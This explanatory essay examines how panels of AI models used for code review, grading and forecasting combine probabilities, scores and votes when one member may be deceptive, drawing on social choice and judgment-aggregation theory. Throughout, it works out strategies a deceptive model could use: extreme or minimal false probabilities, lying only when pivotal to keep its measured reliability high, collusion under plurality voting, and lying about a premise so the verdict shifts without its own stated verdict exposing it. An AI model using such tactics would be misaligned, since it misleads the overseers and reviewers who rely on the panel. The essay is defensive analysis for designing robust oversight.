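# Combining the judgments of several AI models by pooling probabilities, averaging scores or voting, when one of them may be deceptive

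## What the members of a panel report, and how one of them can mislead it

A panel is a group of AI models that all answer the same question. Each model is a member, and whatever it submits is its report. A fixed aggregation rule combines the reports into a single result. The idea of combining judgments is older than AI. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described how around 800 visitors to an English agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses varied a good deal, but the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, treat juries, expert committees, animals choosing a nest site and groups of AI agents as cases of the same problem. They examine whether each rule gives consistent results, whether those results track the truth, and whether a member can gain by misreporting.

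That last question matters more when the members are AI models, because one of them may be deceptive, meaning that it may misreport its judgment to change the panel's decision. How much harm it can do depends on what kind of report the rule takes and how the rule uses it.

The reasons for using a panel vary by field. In code review, it helps that models miss different flaws. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, trained several models on the same set of vulnerable and harmless functions. The models were about equally good overall, but they disagreed on individual functions, and each caught flaws that others missed. In *RealSec-bench* (2026), each model on a panel acts as a security analyst and decides whether a reported vulnerability is real. Another model with more context then settles their disagreements.

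When models grade other models' answers, the concern is that any single judge may have quirks. The five judges in *AURA-Eval* (2026) matched the reference label between 63.0 and 74.1 percent of the time, and none was best on every criterion. When all five agreed, they were right 97.7 percent of the time. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, uses three judges from three companies so that averaging dilutes any judge's bias toward its own company's models.

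A third reason, from forecasting, is that a panel can stand in for a better model. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, set aside the strongest forecaster in each of 16 groups and combined the weaker ones in pairs. An average group had about seventy pairs, and in 11 of the groups at least one pair did at least as well as the excluded forecaster.

Adding models to a panel often improves its judgments less than one would expect from the number of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models erred on the same items so often that their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. On one dataset the best single judge scored 84.2 percent and the whole panel 77.7. Football forecasts in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) also overlapped heavily.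 The probabilities from seven models had a correlation of 0.943, and their average did not beat the individual models by a statistically significant margin.

### Choices, scores and probabilities

A panel member can report a choice, a score or a probability. A choice is one option from a list, such as "flaw" or "no flaw". A score is a position on a scale, such as a grade from 1 to 5. A probability, also called a graded belief, is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how likely the member thinks a claim is to be true.

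What the panel members report limits how their reports can be combined. As Dietrich and List point out, picking the most common answer requires only a list of options, while taking the middle answer requires that the options be ordered from low to high. Averaging also requires the steps on the scale to have a fixed size, so "unlikely" and "likely" cannot be averaged. If experts could just as well state an earthquake's severity on a linear or a logarithmic scale, the average of their estimates depends on that arbitrary choice.

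Scores and probabilities look alike and are easy to confuse. A risk score of 80 out of 100 does not necessarily mean that 80% of such cases are bad. The reviewing agents in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) attach both a severity and a confidence to each finding, and these measure different things. Probabilities can also refer to different things. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, distinguish the probability that a claim is true, given the member's evidence, from the probability of one event that would be enough to make it true. A pooling rule that is right for the first kind of probability can give badly wrong results when applied to the second.

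Scores also lose information. Before a judge model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to every grade it could write. One judge may put nearly all the probability on 4, while another puts 0.40 on 4, 0.35 on 5 and 0.25 on 3. Both write "4". *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that different underlying judgments can produce identical discrete scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the single most likely grade with the average over the whole distribution, and the average picked the better of two answers more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons. With GPT-4o as the judge on a nine-point scale, the two answers' most likely grades tied in 17 percent of cases. In those cases the averages picked the better answer 72 percent of the time, so the judge did have a preference that the grades didn't show.

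A choice discards even more information, because it records only whether a probability is above or below a threshold. Tammet and colleagues give the standard reasoning. Suppose a system must either send an answer to a human reviewer or release it. Review costs c, and releasing a faulty answer costs 1. If the probability of a fault is q, the expected cost of releasing is q, so review is worth it exactly when q is greater than c. A member that assigns a probability of 0.30 to a fault therefore reports "review" when review costs 0.20 and "release" when it costs 0.40, although its probability hasn't changed.

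This has two consequences. At a threshold of 0.20, members that believe 0.21 and 0.99 make the same report, so the strength of belief is gone. And if review later becomes dearer, the old choices are useless: nobody can tell from them which members would still say "review", and the panel has to vote again. Probabilities only need comparing with the new threshold. Scores that put cases in order share some of this advantage. In the workflow that *Cyber-JEV* (2026) proposes for code review, a model scores every function, and the team sorts the scores and inspects as many functions from the top as it has time for. A team with more time can move the cut down the same list. (Nobody has yet run this workflow across real consecutive releases.)

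A panel can apply its threshold before or after combining its members' judgments. In what Sun and colleagues call hard voting, each member compares its own probability with 0.5, and the panel counts the resulting choices. In soft voting, the panel averages the probabilities and compares the average with 0.5. Soft voting generally did better in their tests, where all members were honest.

### Calibration and the Brier score

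A member is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the claims it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out true. But a calibrated member may still not distinguish true claims from false ones. If one code change in ten contains a flaw, a member that gives every change a 0.10 probability of being flawed is perfectly calibrated.

The Brier score measures accuracy as well. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time earns 0.25. If a member really believes q and reports p, it should expect a score of

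q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. A member that cares only about its own Brier score therefore does best by being honest. The formula offers no such protection against a member that cares about what the panel decides.

Counting correct decisions is a poor substitute for a score of this kind. For reports of 0.30 and 0.80, three common rules for combining two probabilities give 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63. Tammet and colleagues prove that the three results fall on the same side of 0.5 for any two reports, so counting correct decisions at that threshold cannot distinguish the rules. The Brier score can distinguish them because it in effect gives equal weight to errors at every possible threshold.

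### One panel, two profiles

A small example lets us compare rules on the same numbers. Five models each read a proposed code change and report the probability that it contains a security flaw. The panel blocks the change if the collective probability is 0.5 or above. A profile is a complete set of reports, one from each model.

| Member | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
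| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.01 (honestly believes 0.60) | 0.98 |

In profile A the first four members are honest and the fifth is deceptive. Its own estimate of the probability of a flaw is also above 0.5, but it reports 0.01 to get the change approved. In profile B all five are honest, the change has a flaw, and only the fifth member has found it. The fifth member's Brier score on this question is 0.0004, while each member that reported 0.45 scores 0.3025. Those members may still be well calibrated, since 45 percent of the changes they rate at 0.45 should contain a flaw, and this was one of them.

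Each profile has one report far from the rest, which is a lie in A but the only useful report in B. The five numbers alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, and this is the basic difficulty with every rule that protects a panel by giving less weight to outliers.

### What a deceptive member knows and wants

Deception is different from error. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false and intends the receiver to accept it as true. Accuracy is a separate matter of whether the model's beliefs match the facts. By this standard, the four cautious members in profile B are honest, and the fifth member in profile A is lying even if the code turns out to be clean.

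A deceptive member can mislead the panel more effectively if it can see the other members' reports. If it has only the rule and the threshold, it must guess how far to shift its own report. An extreme report such as 0.01 is the safe choice, but it is conspicuous. If it can also see the other reports, it can work out the smallest lie that changes the decision, and a small lie looks like ordinary disagreement. Collecting reports privately and all at once helps, but probably less than it would with people. When models agree as closely as the football forecasters did, a member can predict the others' reports fairly well from its own honest judgment.

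Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, assume worst-case adversaries who know the true answer and all the honest reports, may collude, and can report anything the format allows. The rule's designer does not know the adversaries' goal. Guo and Kong's opening example is a sports contest with five judges, in which a briber may want the athlete's score raised or lowered.

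A deceptive member of the code panel may likewise try to get a dangerous change approved or to hold up harmless work. Letting any single alarm block a change protects against the first as long as one honest member raises the alarm, but it does nothing to stop the second. Some adversaries have no fixed direction and aim only to make the answer wrong. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) defines adversaries this way and notes that a few can corrupt a whole team's answer. Bias can have similar effects without intent. When *M-GATE* checked its three judges for favouritism towards their own companies' models, nearly all of it came from one judge.

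It also matters whether the member always lies or lies only when it benefits. Constant lying is easy to detect, and even useful. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), a council of models with one persistently adversarial member estimated each member's reliability from past answers. The estimate was about 0.18 for the adversary and 0.64 to 0.66 for the genuine members. The rule then gave the adversary's vote a negative weight, so its support for an answer counted against that answer. But if a member that would otherwise be right 65 percent of the time lied in one case out of a hundred, its measured reliability would still be at least 64 percent, which is hardly distinguishable from an honest member's.

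### Three kinds of resistance

People who call an aggregation rule "robust" may have any of three properties in mind, and a rule can have one without the others.

A rule is strategy-proof if no member can get a result it prefers by misreporting. Averaging is not strategy-proof, because a member whose judgment is above the average can raise the average by reporting a number higher than its judgment. Dietrich and List say that a member can manipulate a rule if an honest report would leave the result different from the member's own judgment and some false report would move the result towards that judgment. They add that whether a member uses such an opportunity depends on what it knows of the others' judgments and on whether it cares about being truthful.

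Dietrich and List's definition of strategy-proofness assumes that each member prefers a result close to its own judgment, which may not hold on an AI panel. The fifth member in profile A has a judgment of 0.60 but tries to make the result as low as possible. A proof that a rule is strategy-proof in this sense rules out exaggeration by members that want their honest view to prevail, but it doesn't rule out sabotage by a member like this one.

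A member's influence is the largest change it can make to the collective result by changing its report, whatever its motive. If one of Galton's 800 fairgoers had guessed a million pounds, the average would have risen by about 1,250 pounds, more than the weight of the ox, but the middle guess would hardly have moved. The breakdown point is the smallest share of members that can push the result as far as they like by choosing what they report. Weights have no upper limit, so a single wild guess can move their average anywhere. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so the equivalent measure for them is how many members must lie to move the result to one of those limits.

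A rule is strategy-proof if no member can bring the result closer to its honest view by lying. This doesn't require each member's influence to be small: letting one fixed member always decide alone is strategy-proof, but gives that member total influence. Nor does small influence make a rule strategy-proof. When a hundred members average their probabilities, none can move the result by more than 0.01, but a member can still pull the average towards its honest view by exaggerating.

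A member is pivotal if changing its report, with the others held fixed, would change the decision. Whether it is pivotal depends on the case as well as on the rule for combining reports. With a threshold of 0.5, lowering the collective probability by 0.01 changes the decision if that probability is 0.505 but not if it is 0.80. Political scientists have long measured a voter's power by how often their vote decides the outcome, and *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) applied this measure to panels of AI judges. Seven models voted on whether each of 3,241 pieces of code was correct. Changing one vote can overturn the majority on a panel of seven only if the tally is 4 to 3, which happened in 16.2 percent of cases. Only the four judges on the winning side could then have reversed the result by switching, so the average judge was pivotal in roughly 9 percent of cases.

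That figure is reassuring only if the liar has to pick its cases at random. A liar that knows the other votes can lie only in the close cases and keep a good record by staying honest in the remaining 91 percent. The panel is already least accurate in those close cases. Shu's judges were right on 82.4 percent of all the code they saw, but on only 62.1 percent of the pieces that split them 4 to 3.

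## Majority voting on a single question

Each member votes for one option. Under majority rule, an option wins if it gets more than half the votes. Under plurality rule, the option with the most votes wins, even if most members voted for something else. The two rules always agree when an odd number of members choose between two options. But if five members split 2–2–1 over three options, no option has a majority, and plurality rule needs a way to break the tie.

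On the code panel, a member votes "flaw" if it reports a probability of 0.5 or above. In profile A, the vote is four to one for a flaw, so the panel blocks the change and the lie fails. The fifth member reported 0.01, but 0.49 would have had the same effect. A member can shrink a lead by at most two votes by switching sides. If the honest members all agree, three of the five have to lie to reverse the decision.

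In profile B the vote is four to one against a flaw, and the panel approves faulty code. The cap on each member's influence, which stopped the liar in profile A, also stops the one member that found the problem from changing the result. That member is 98 percent sure, while the others lean only slightly the other way, but all their votes count equally. A panel could weight the votes, but it would then need to set the weights in a way that a liar can't exploit.

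### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. The modern version, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and independently of the others, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows.

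Take five members that are each right 70 percent of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.837.

Now suppose that one of the five knows the right answer and always votes against it. At least three of the four honest members must then be right, and the probability of that is

4(0.7)³(0.3) + (0.7)⁴ = 0.652.

Asking a single honest member would be more accurate than this vote, at 0.70. The liar changes the result only when the honest members split two to two, which happens with probability 6(0.7)²(0.3)² = 0.265. An honest fifth member would break 70 percent of these ties correctly, while the liar breaks none correctly, which accounts for the whole drop of 0.185.

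A less knowledgeable liar does less harm. If its judgment is right only 70 percent of the time, like the others', and it always votes against that judgment, it will vote correctly by accident 30 percent of the time. The panel's accuracy is then 73.1 percent, slightly better than a single honest member's.

One liar matters less on larger panels because the honest members rarely split evenly. In this table, each honest member is again right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others.

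| Members | Accuracy, all honest | Accuracy, one always votes wrongly | Chance that the liar is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.490 | 0.420 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.652 | 0.265 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.850 | 0.103 |
| 21 | 0.974 | 0.952 | 0.031 |

With two liars on the panel of eleven, accuracy falls to 0.730, and with three it falls to 0.552. Adding members doesn't help if the liars' share stays too high. List and Goodin (2001) point out in *Epistemic Democracy* that a jury theorem still holds when some voters are better than others, provided that their average probability of being right is above one half. If a fraction f of the members always votes wrongly and the rest are right 70 percent of the time, the average is 0.7(1 − f), which is above one half only when f is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. Above that share, a large enough panel is almost certain to be wrong.

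A liar that is harmless on the full panel may also become pivotal if some members fail to answer. In *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026) measure a model's effect by averaging over every smaller panel it could have joined, breaking ties at random. If the code in profile A really has a flaw, the liar changes nothing on the panel of five, but by their formula it lowers the chance of a correct decision by 0.125 on average. The whole reduction comes from cases where only one honest member is present and the liar's vote forces a tie.

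List and Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality voting among more than two options. Voters don't have to be right more than half the time, as long as each is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. The guarantee is weak for small groups, though. If each voter picks the correct option with probability 0.40 and the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option wins outright with probability 0.410 among 11 voters, which is barely better than a single voter's 0.40. That probability rises to 0.605 among 51 voters and 0.965 among 1,001.

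Having many options also makes collusion easier. If the three honest members of a panel of five each choose a different option, the two deceptive members can win with two votes by agreeing on a fourth.

### When members make the same mistakes

Members' votes can be correlated even if the members never communicate, because the same evidence or habits of thought may mislead all of them. In code review, a false comment that the program has already checked its input might fool the whole panel.

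Suppose five changes in six are straightforward, and each member judges them correctly 80 percent of the time. The rest are misleading, and each member judges them correctly only 20 percent of the time. Each member is then right 70 percent of the time overall. But a very large panel will be right about nearly all the straightforward changes and wrong about nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy levels off at 5/6, or about 83 percent. A panel of just five members with the same 70 percent accuracy would do slightly better if their errors were fully independent.

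The nine judges that Kohli found to be worth about two independent votes included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Stronger models have since overtaken all four. Three of the four tests each used 1,000 questions from a collection in which 100 people had labelled every item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. In two of these, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. In the fourth test, RewardBench, they chose the better of two AI answers.

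The number of effective votes comes from a formula for the value of a correlated sample. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. On MNLI the correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. The first five already provide 1.96 of that, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

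Kohli also tried to improve on the plain vote. One method gave more weight to accurate judges, using the correct answers to measure accuracy. Another, the Dawid–Skene method, estimated each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that Kohli predicted by simulation for judges that were just as accurate individually but erred independently. All figures are percentages.

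| Test | Best single judge | Majority vote | Weighted by accuracy | Dawid–Skene | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 84.2 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 95.5 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 99.5 |

Neither method closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges. A third method, which chose weights to offset shared errors, gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. The best single judge did better than the panel on three of the four tests, but identifying that judge requires knowing the correct answers.

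Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair, and a panel with one judge from each family had only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, since people also disagree about many of these sentences. This probably explains part of the low accuracy on MNLI, but RewardBench has fixed answers, and the nine judges were worth only 1.99 independent votes there. Kohli acknowledges that the figure may not be similar for code review. If it were, the four cautious votes in profile B would be worth about 1.8 independent ones, and majority rule would still count them as four.

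Kohli's panel had no deceptive member, so this account of how correlation affects a liar's chances rests on reasoning, not experiment. Suppose that on any one question the honest members all have the same chance of being right and vote independently. That chance varies from question to question, following a beta distribution with a mean of 0.7 and enough spread to give their errors a correlation of 0.39.

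When the honest members of a five-member panel tend to be right or wrong together, the four of them split evenly in 14.5 percent of cases, compared with 26.5 percent when their errors are independent. The liar can therefore decide the outcome less often and lowers the panel's accuracy by less. But this panel's accuracy is only 0.731 even with all five members honest, and the liar lowers it to 0.650, almost exactly the accuracy of the independent panel with a liar.

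On large panels, correlation of this kind helps the liar. In a panel of 51, its vote decides the outcome about 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.14 percent if the honest members are independent. This is because on some questions every honest member has a nearly even chance of being right, so even a large panel can split almost evenly. Kohli's judges also had close votes. They split five to four on 116 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and the majority was right on only 47 percent of those.

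### Voting strategically

When a panel decides between two options by simple majority, a member that wants one of them to win can never gain by voting for the other, because switching its vote either makes no difference or makes the other option win. Majority rule is therefore strategy-proof with respect to what members want, but this property doesn't stop a saboteur like the liar in profile A.

A member that wants only a correct decision can have a reason to vote against its own judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the example of a juror who believes a defendant is guilty. The juror's vote matters only if the other eight jurors split evenly. In that case, four competent people believe the defendant is innocent, which is a reason to be less sure of guilt.

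In a majority vote, a member can sometimes help the group by voting against its own judgment. Suppose half of all code changes have a flaw, and each of five members raises an alarm on 90 percent of the flawed changes and 40 percent of the clean ones. Based on its own alarm alone, a member should put the probability of a flaw at 69 percent. But its vote changes the outcome only if the other four split two to two, which is about seven times as likely when the change is clean. Given both its alarm and that split, the probability of a flaw is only 24 percent, so the member should vote "no flaw".

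This reasoning assumes that the other members vote honestly, so it fails if they all adopt it. Changing the rule can also remove the temptation. If the panel in this example blocked a change only when at least four members raised an alarm, each member would again do best by voting honestly. A model that doesn't know it is on a panel presumably won't reason this way.

With three or more options, members that simply want a particular result can also gain by misvoting. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this in the 1970s. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks a single winner without using chance and allows voters to have any preferences. If at least three options can win, either one voter always gets their way, or some voter can, in some situation, get a result they prefer by misreporting. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives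 the theorem from a more general one about games, so replacing the ballot with some other kind of report doesn't avoid the problem.

For example, suppose the code panel chooses by plurality between approving a change, requesting revisions and blocking it, with ties going to approval. Two members vote to approve and two to request revisions. The fifth ranks blocking first and approval last. If it votes honestly for blocking, the other two options tie and the change is approved. If it votes for revisions instead, revisions win three to two, but the panel records no support for blocking, even though one member ranked it first.

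The theorem guarantees only that such situations exist. It does not show how often they occur or whether a member would recognise one, and in this example the fifth member has to know how the others will vote. One way around the theorem is to pick a member at random and adopt its choice. This rule is strategy-proof, but a liar on a panel of five then decides one case in five. If the other four are each right 70 percent of the time and the liar never is, accuracy falls to 56 percent.

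Dasgupta and Maskin prove that majority rule, applied to the options in pairs, also remains strategy-proof as long as the members' possible preferences never produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Alternatively, a panel can split a three-way choice into separate yes-or-no votes, but the answers may then contradict one another.

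## Voting on connected questions, and lying about the reasons

When a panel votes yes or no separately on logically connected questions, the results can contradict one another even if each member's own answers are consistent. The questions are usually connected when the panel has to give reasons for its verdict.

Suppose three AI reviewers examine a code change that processes some input. They vote on whether the input is untrusted (p), meaning an attacker could have written it, and whether the code's check on that input is faulty (q). The change has a flaw if and only if both are true. A faulty check does no harm on trusted input, and a sound check makes untrusted input safe. The premises are p and q, and the conclusion is "there is a flaw".

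| Reviewer | p: the input is untrusted | q: the check is faulty | p and q: there is a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The panel finds that the input is untrusted (p), that the check is faulty (q) and that there is no flaw, each by two votes to one. These findings cannot all be true, although each reviewer's own answers are consistent. The majorities for p and q are different pairs of reviewers, and only reviewer 1 is in both.

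The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in 1986, using a court of three judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if the contract prohibited an action and the defendant took it. If the judges answer as the reviewers do, a vote on liability clears the defendant, but votes on the two issues imply liability. Kornhauser later named this the doctrinal paradox. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) notes that Vacca had published a similar example in 1921. The philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that the same thing can happen to any group that reasons together, and called it the discursive dilemma. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) describes how Pettit also shifted the emphasis from the disagreement between two respectable procedures to the contradiction among the group's judgments.

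Software agents can run into the problem even when they are not part of a formal panel. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, imagines an agent that recommends a fantasy film only if the user is over thirteen, has watched at least two other fantasy films and has not expressed dislike of the books. The agent may collect these facts from several websites that contradict one another.

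### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. Their theorem covers any panel of two or more members that votes on p, on q and on "p and q". It sets four conditions:

- The rule must work for every combination of reports in which each member's own answers are complete and consistent (universal domain).
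- It must treat members equally, so that the result stays the same if two members swap reports (anonymity).
- It must treat propositions equally. The panel's answer on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and if the same members accept two propositions, the panel accepts both or neither (systematicity).
- The panel's own answers must be complete and consistent. It must accept either each proposition or its negation, and everything it accepts must be able to be true together.

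No rule meets all four. The proof uses the votes in the table. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the panel's verdict on a proposition depends only on its number of supporters, and that propositions with equal support get the same verdict. Here p, q and "no flaw" each have two supporters, so the panel must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the panel rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept that the input is trusted, the check is sound and there is a flaw, which is also a contradiction.

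For larger odd panels, List and Pettit add members in pairs, where one member says yes to p, q and the conclusion, and the other says no to all three. Each pair adds one supporter to p, one to q and one to "no flaw", so the argument still works. For even panels, it is enough that half the members say "flaw" and half say "no flaw", because the panel must then accept both or neither.

Systematicity is the easiest of these conditions to question. A panel might reasonably require more votes for "there is a flaw" than for "the input is untrusted". It might also drop anonymity and give its best reviewer extra weight. Later results show that neither change is enough in general. The theorem that Mongin calls canonical began with work by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe. It keeps only the part of systematicity called independence, which requires the panel's answer to each question to depend only on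 the members' answers to that question. The number of votes needed may vary between questions.

The theorem replaces anonymity with the weaker requirement that no member be a dictator, whose answers always become the panel's. The panel must also accept whatever all its members accept, and extra support must never turn acceptance into rejection (monotonicity). If the questions are connected tightly enough, no rule satisfies even these conditions. A second version drops monotonicity but adds one more mild condition on the questions.

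The table shows why power ends up with one member. If reviewers 1 and 2 can make the panel accept p, and reviewers 1 and 3 can make it accept q, then a consistent panel must also accept "flaw", which only reviewer 1 supports. List sketches the general proof. Because the questions are tightly connected, a group that can decide one of them can decide them all. If two groups can each decide the questions, the members they share can too. Repeating this step shrinks the deciding group to a single member.

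Questions are connected "tightly enough" if a chain of inferences leads from any answer to any of the questions to every other answer, a condition Mongin calls path-connectedness. Each step may assume some further answers. For instance, p leads to "flaw" if we assume q. The reviewers' questions meet this condition if the reviewers also vote on the rule that a flaw means p and q. If they take that rule as given, the questions don't meet it, because no chain leads from a "no" to a "yes".

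When questions fail the test, some rule other than dictatorship works. Here, the panel can require unanimity for a yes to p, q or "flaw", and answer no otherwise. Its answers are always consistent, because all the reviewers say "flaw" exactly when all of them accept both premises. But any single reviewer can get any change approved by answering no to "flaw".

### Premises, conclusions, fixed orders and compromises

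In practice, panels avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the conditions. Under premise-based voting, the panel votes on p and q and derives the conclusion, so in the example it finds a flaw. This violates systematicity, because the panel handles the conclusion differently from the premises. Under conclusion-based voting, the panel votes only on whether there is a flaw, and in the example it finds none. This gives up completeness, so if the panel does block a change, it has no collective view of what the developer needs to fix.

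In a 2007 paper on strategic voting, Dietrich and List mention an argument for premise voting based on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong about each premise, and certain independence assumptions hold, premise voting is more likely to reach the correct conclusion. The size of this advantage depends on the number of members and on the case.

Suppose each reviewer is right about each premise 70 percent of the time, independently. A reviewer recognises a real flaw only if it gets both premises right, which happens 49 percent of the time. Five such reviewers catch 48 percent of flaws by voting on the conclusion and 70 percent by voting on the premises. But when only one premise is true, premise voting raises a false alarm in 14 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for conclusion voting.

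Adding reviewers widens the gap. With eleven, premise voting catches 85 percent of flaws. Conclusion voting catches only 47 percent, because each reviewer is slightly more likely to miss a flaw than to see it. Whenever a majority votes "flaw", majorities also accept both premises, so the difference between the two catch rates is the share of flawed changes on which the votes contradict one another. This dilemma occurs on 22 percent of flawed changes with five reviewers and 38 percent with eleven.

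Premise voting can overrule a unanimous panel. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But every premise passes by two votes to one, so premise voting approves the sacrifice.

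*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) gives the opposite case, with "or" in place of "and". This version would be more worrying in code review. Suppose a change is unsafe if it contains any of three bugs, and each reviewer has found a different bug. All three reviewers consider the change unsafe, but each bug gets only one vote, so premise voting approves the change. With only two premises, premise voting cannot overturn a unanimous judgment in either case. In the "and" case, for example, a reviewer that sees no flaw accepts at most one of p and q, so there cannot be enough yes votes for a majority on both.

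It isn't always clear which questions should count as premises, either. List and Pettit observe that one person's conclusion may be another's premise. A reviewer that has just watched an attack succeed may be more confident that a flaw exists than it is about either reason for it.

A more general approach is to settle the questions in a fixed order, taking a majority vote on each one unless earlier answers already determine it. If the panel settles p, then q, then the conclusion, it finds a flaw. If it settles the conclusion first and then p, it finds no flaw and an untrusted input, so the check must be sound. If it settles the conclusion first and then q, it finds no flaw and a faulty check, so the input must be trusted. The same votes give three different results, so whoever sets the order has a lot of power over the outcome.

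Distance-based rules avoid ranking the questions. For each consistent set of answers, the panel counts how many of the members' individual answers the set contradicts, then chooses the set with the lowest count. If the majority's answers are consistent, this rule gives the same result as majority voting. On the reviewers' votes, yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no and no-yes-no each contradict four of the nine individual answers, and no-no-no contradicts five. The panel therefore needs a way to break a three-way tie, and the tied sets differ on whether there is a flaw.

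List also reviews two ways to keep a separate vote on every question. The first is to accept a proposition only if more than two thirds of the members do. Any three groups of that size have a member in common, so the panel could accept p, q and "no flaw" together only if some member had accepted all three and so contradicted itself. On a panel of three, more than two thirds means everyone, so the votes in the table would leave all three questions open.

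The other possibility is that the reviewers can be ordered, perhaps from most to least suspicious, so that the supporters of each proposition are all on one side of its opponents. The majority's answers then match the middle reviewer's, so they are consistent. Models that differ only in how cautious they are might fit this pattern, but a deceptive reviewer can break it. If the honest answers are yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no and no-no-no, the third reviewer can recreate the contradiction by reporting no-yes-no.

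### Changing the verdict by lying about a premise

If the panel in the table uses premise voting, honest reports lead it to find a flaw. Reviewer 2 judges that the input is untrusted but the check is sound, so there is no flaw. It already votes no on q and is outvoted, but if it also votes no on p, p fails by two votes to one and the panel finds no flaw. Reviewer 3 could get the same result by voting no on q.

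In profile A, the deceptive member hid its real view of the verdict. Reviewer 2, by contrast, lies only about a reason. It would answer sincerely if asked whether there is a flaw, so comparing its stated verdict with its real one would not expose it.

The lie also leaves on record a false finding that the input is trusted. List and Pettit point out that groups often have to decide new questions in light of judgments they have already recorded. If the panel later reviews another change that uses the same input, it may wrongly approve that one too.

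When questions are connected, Dietrich and List also count a rule as manipulable if a member can make the panel's answer to one question match its own by answering another question falsely. Manipulability depends only on the rule, whereas strategy-proofness also depends on what the members want. Reviewer 2 could change the verdict by lying, but it has no reason to if it cares only about the panel's findings on the input and the check.

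They prove that a rule that accepts all consistent reports is non-manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic. These two properties are enough because independence prevents a false answer about p from affecting the verdict, and monotonicity prevents a false answer about the verdict itself from moving the verdict towards the member's real view.

Dietrich and List (2005) prove the converse in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, an earlier version of the paper, by changing reports one member at a time. If a rule is not independent, the panel can reach different verdicts on two profiles even though every member gives the same answer about the verdict in both. As the reports are switched from one profile to the other, at some point a single member's switch changes the panel's verdict, while that member's own answer about the verdict stays the same. The panel therefore disagrees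 with this member either before or after the switch. If the member's report at that point is honest, it could make the panel agree with it by submitting the other report.

Premise voting is not independent, and reviewer 2 exploits this. It could also manipulate the distance-based rule by reporting no-no-no instead of yes-no-no. No-yes-no would then contradict only three of the nine reported answers and win outright instead of being in a three-way tie, making the verdict certain to be "no flaw".

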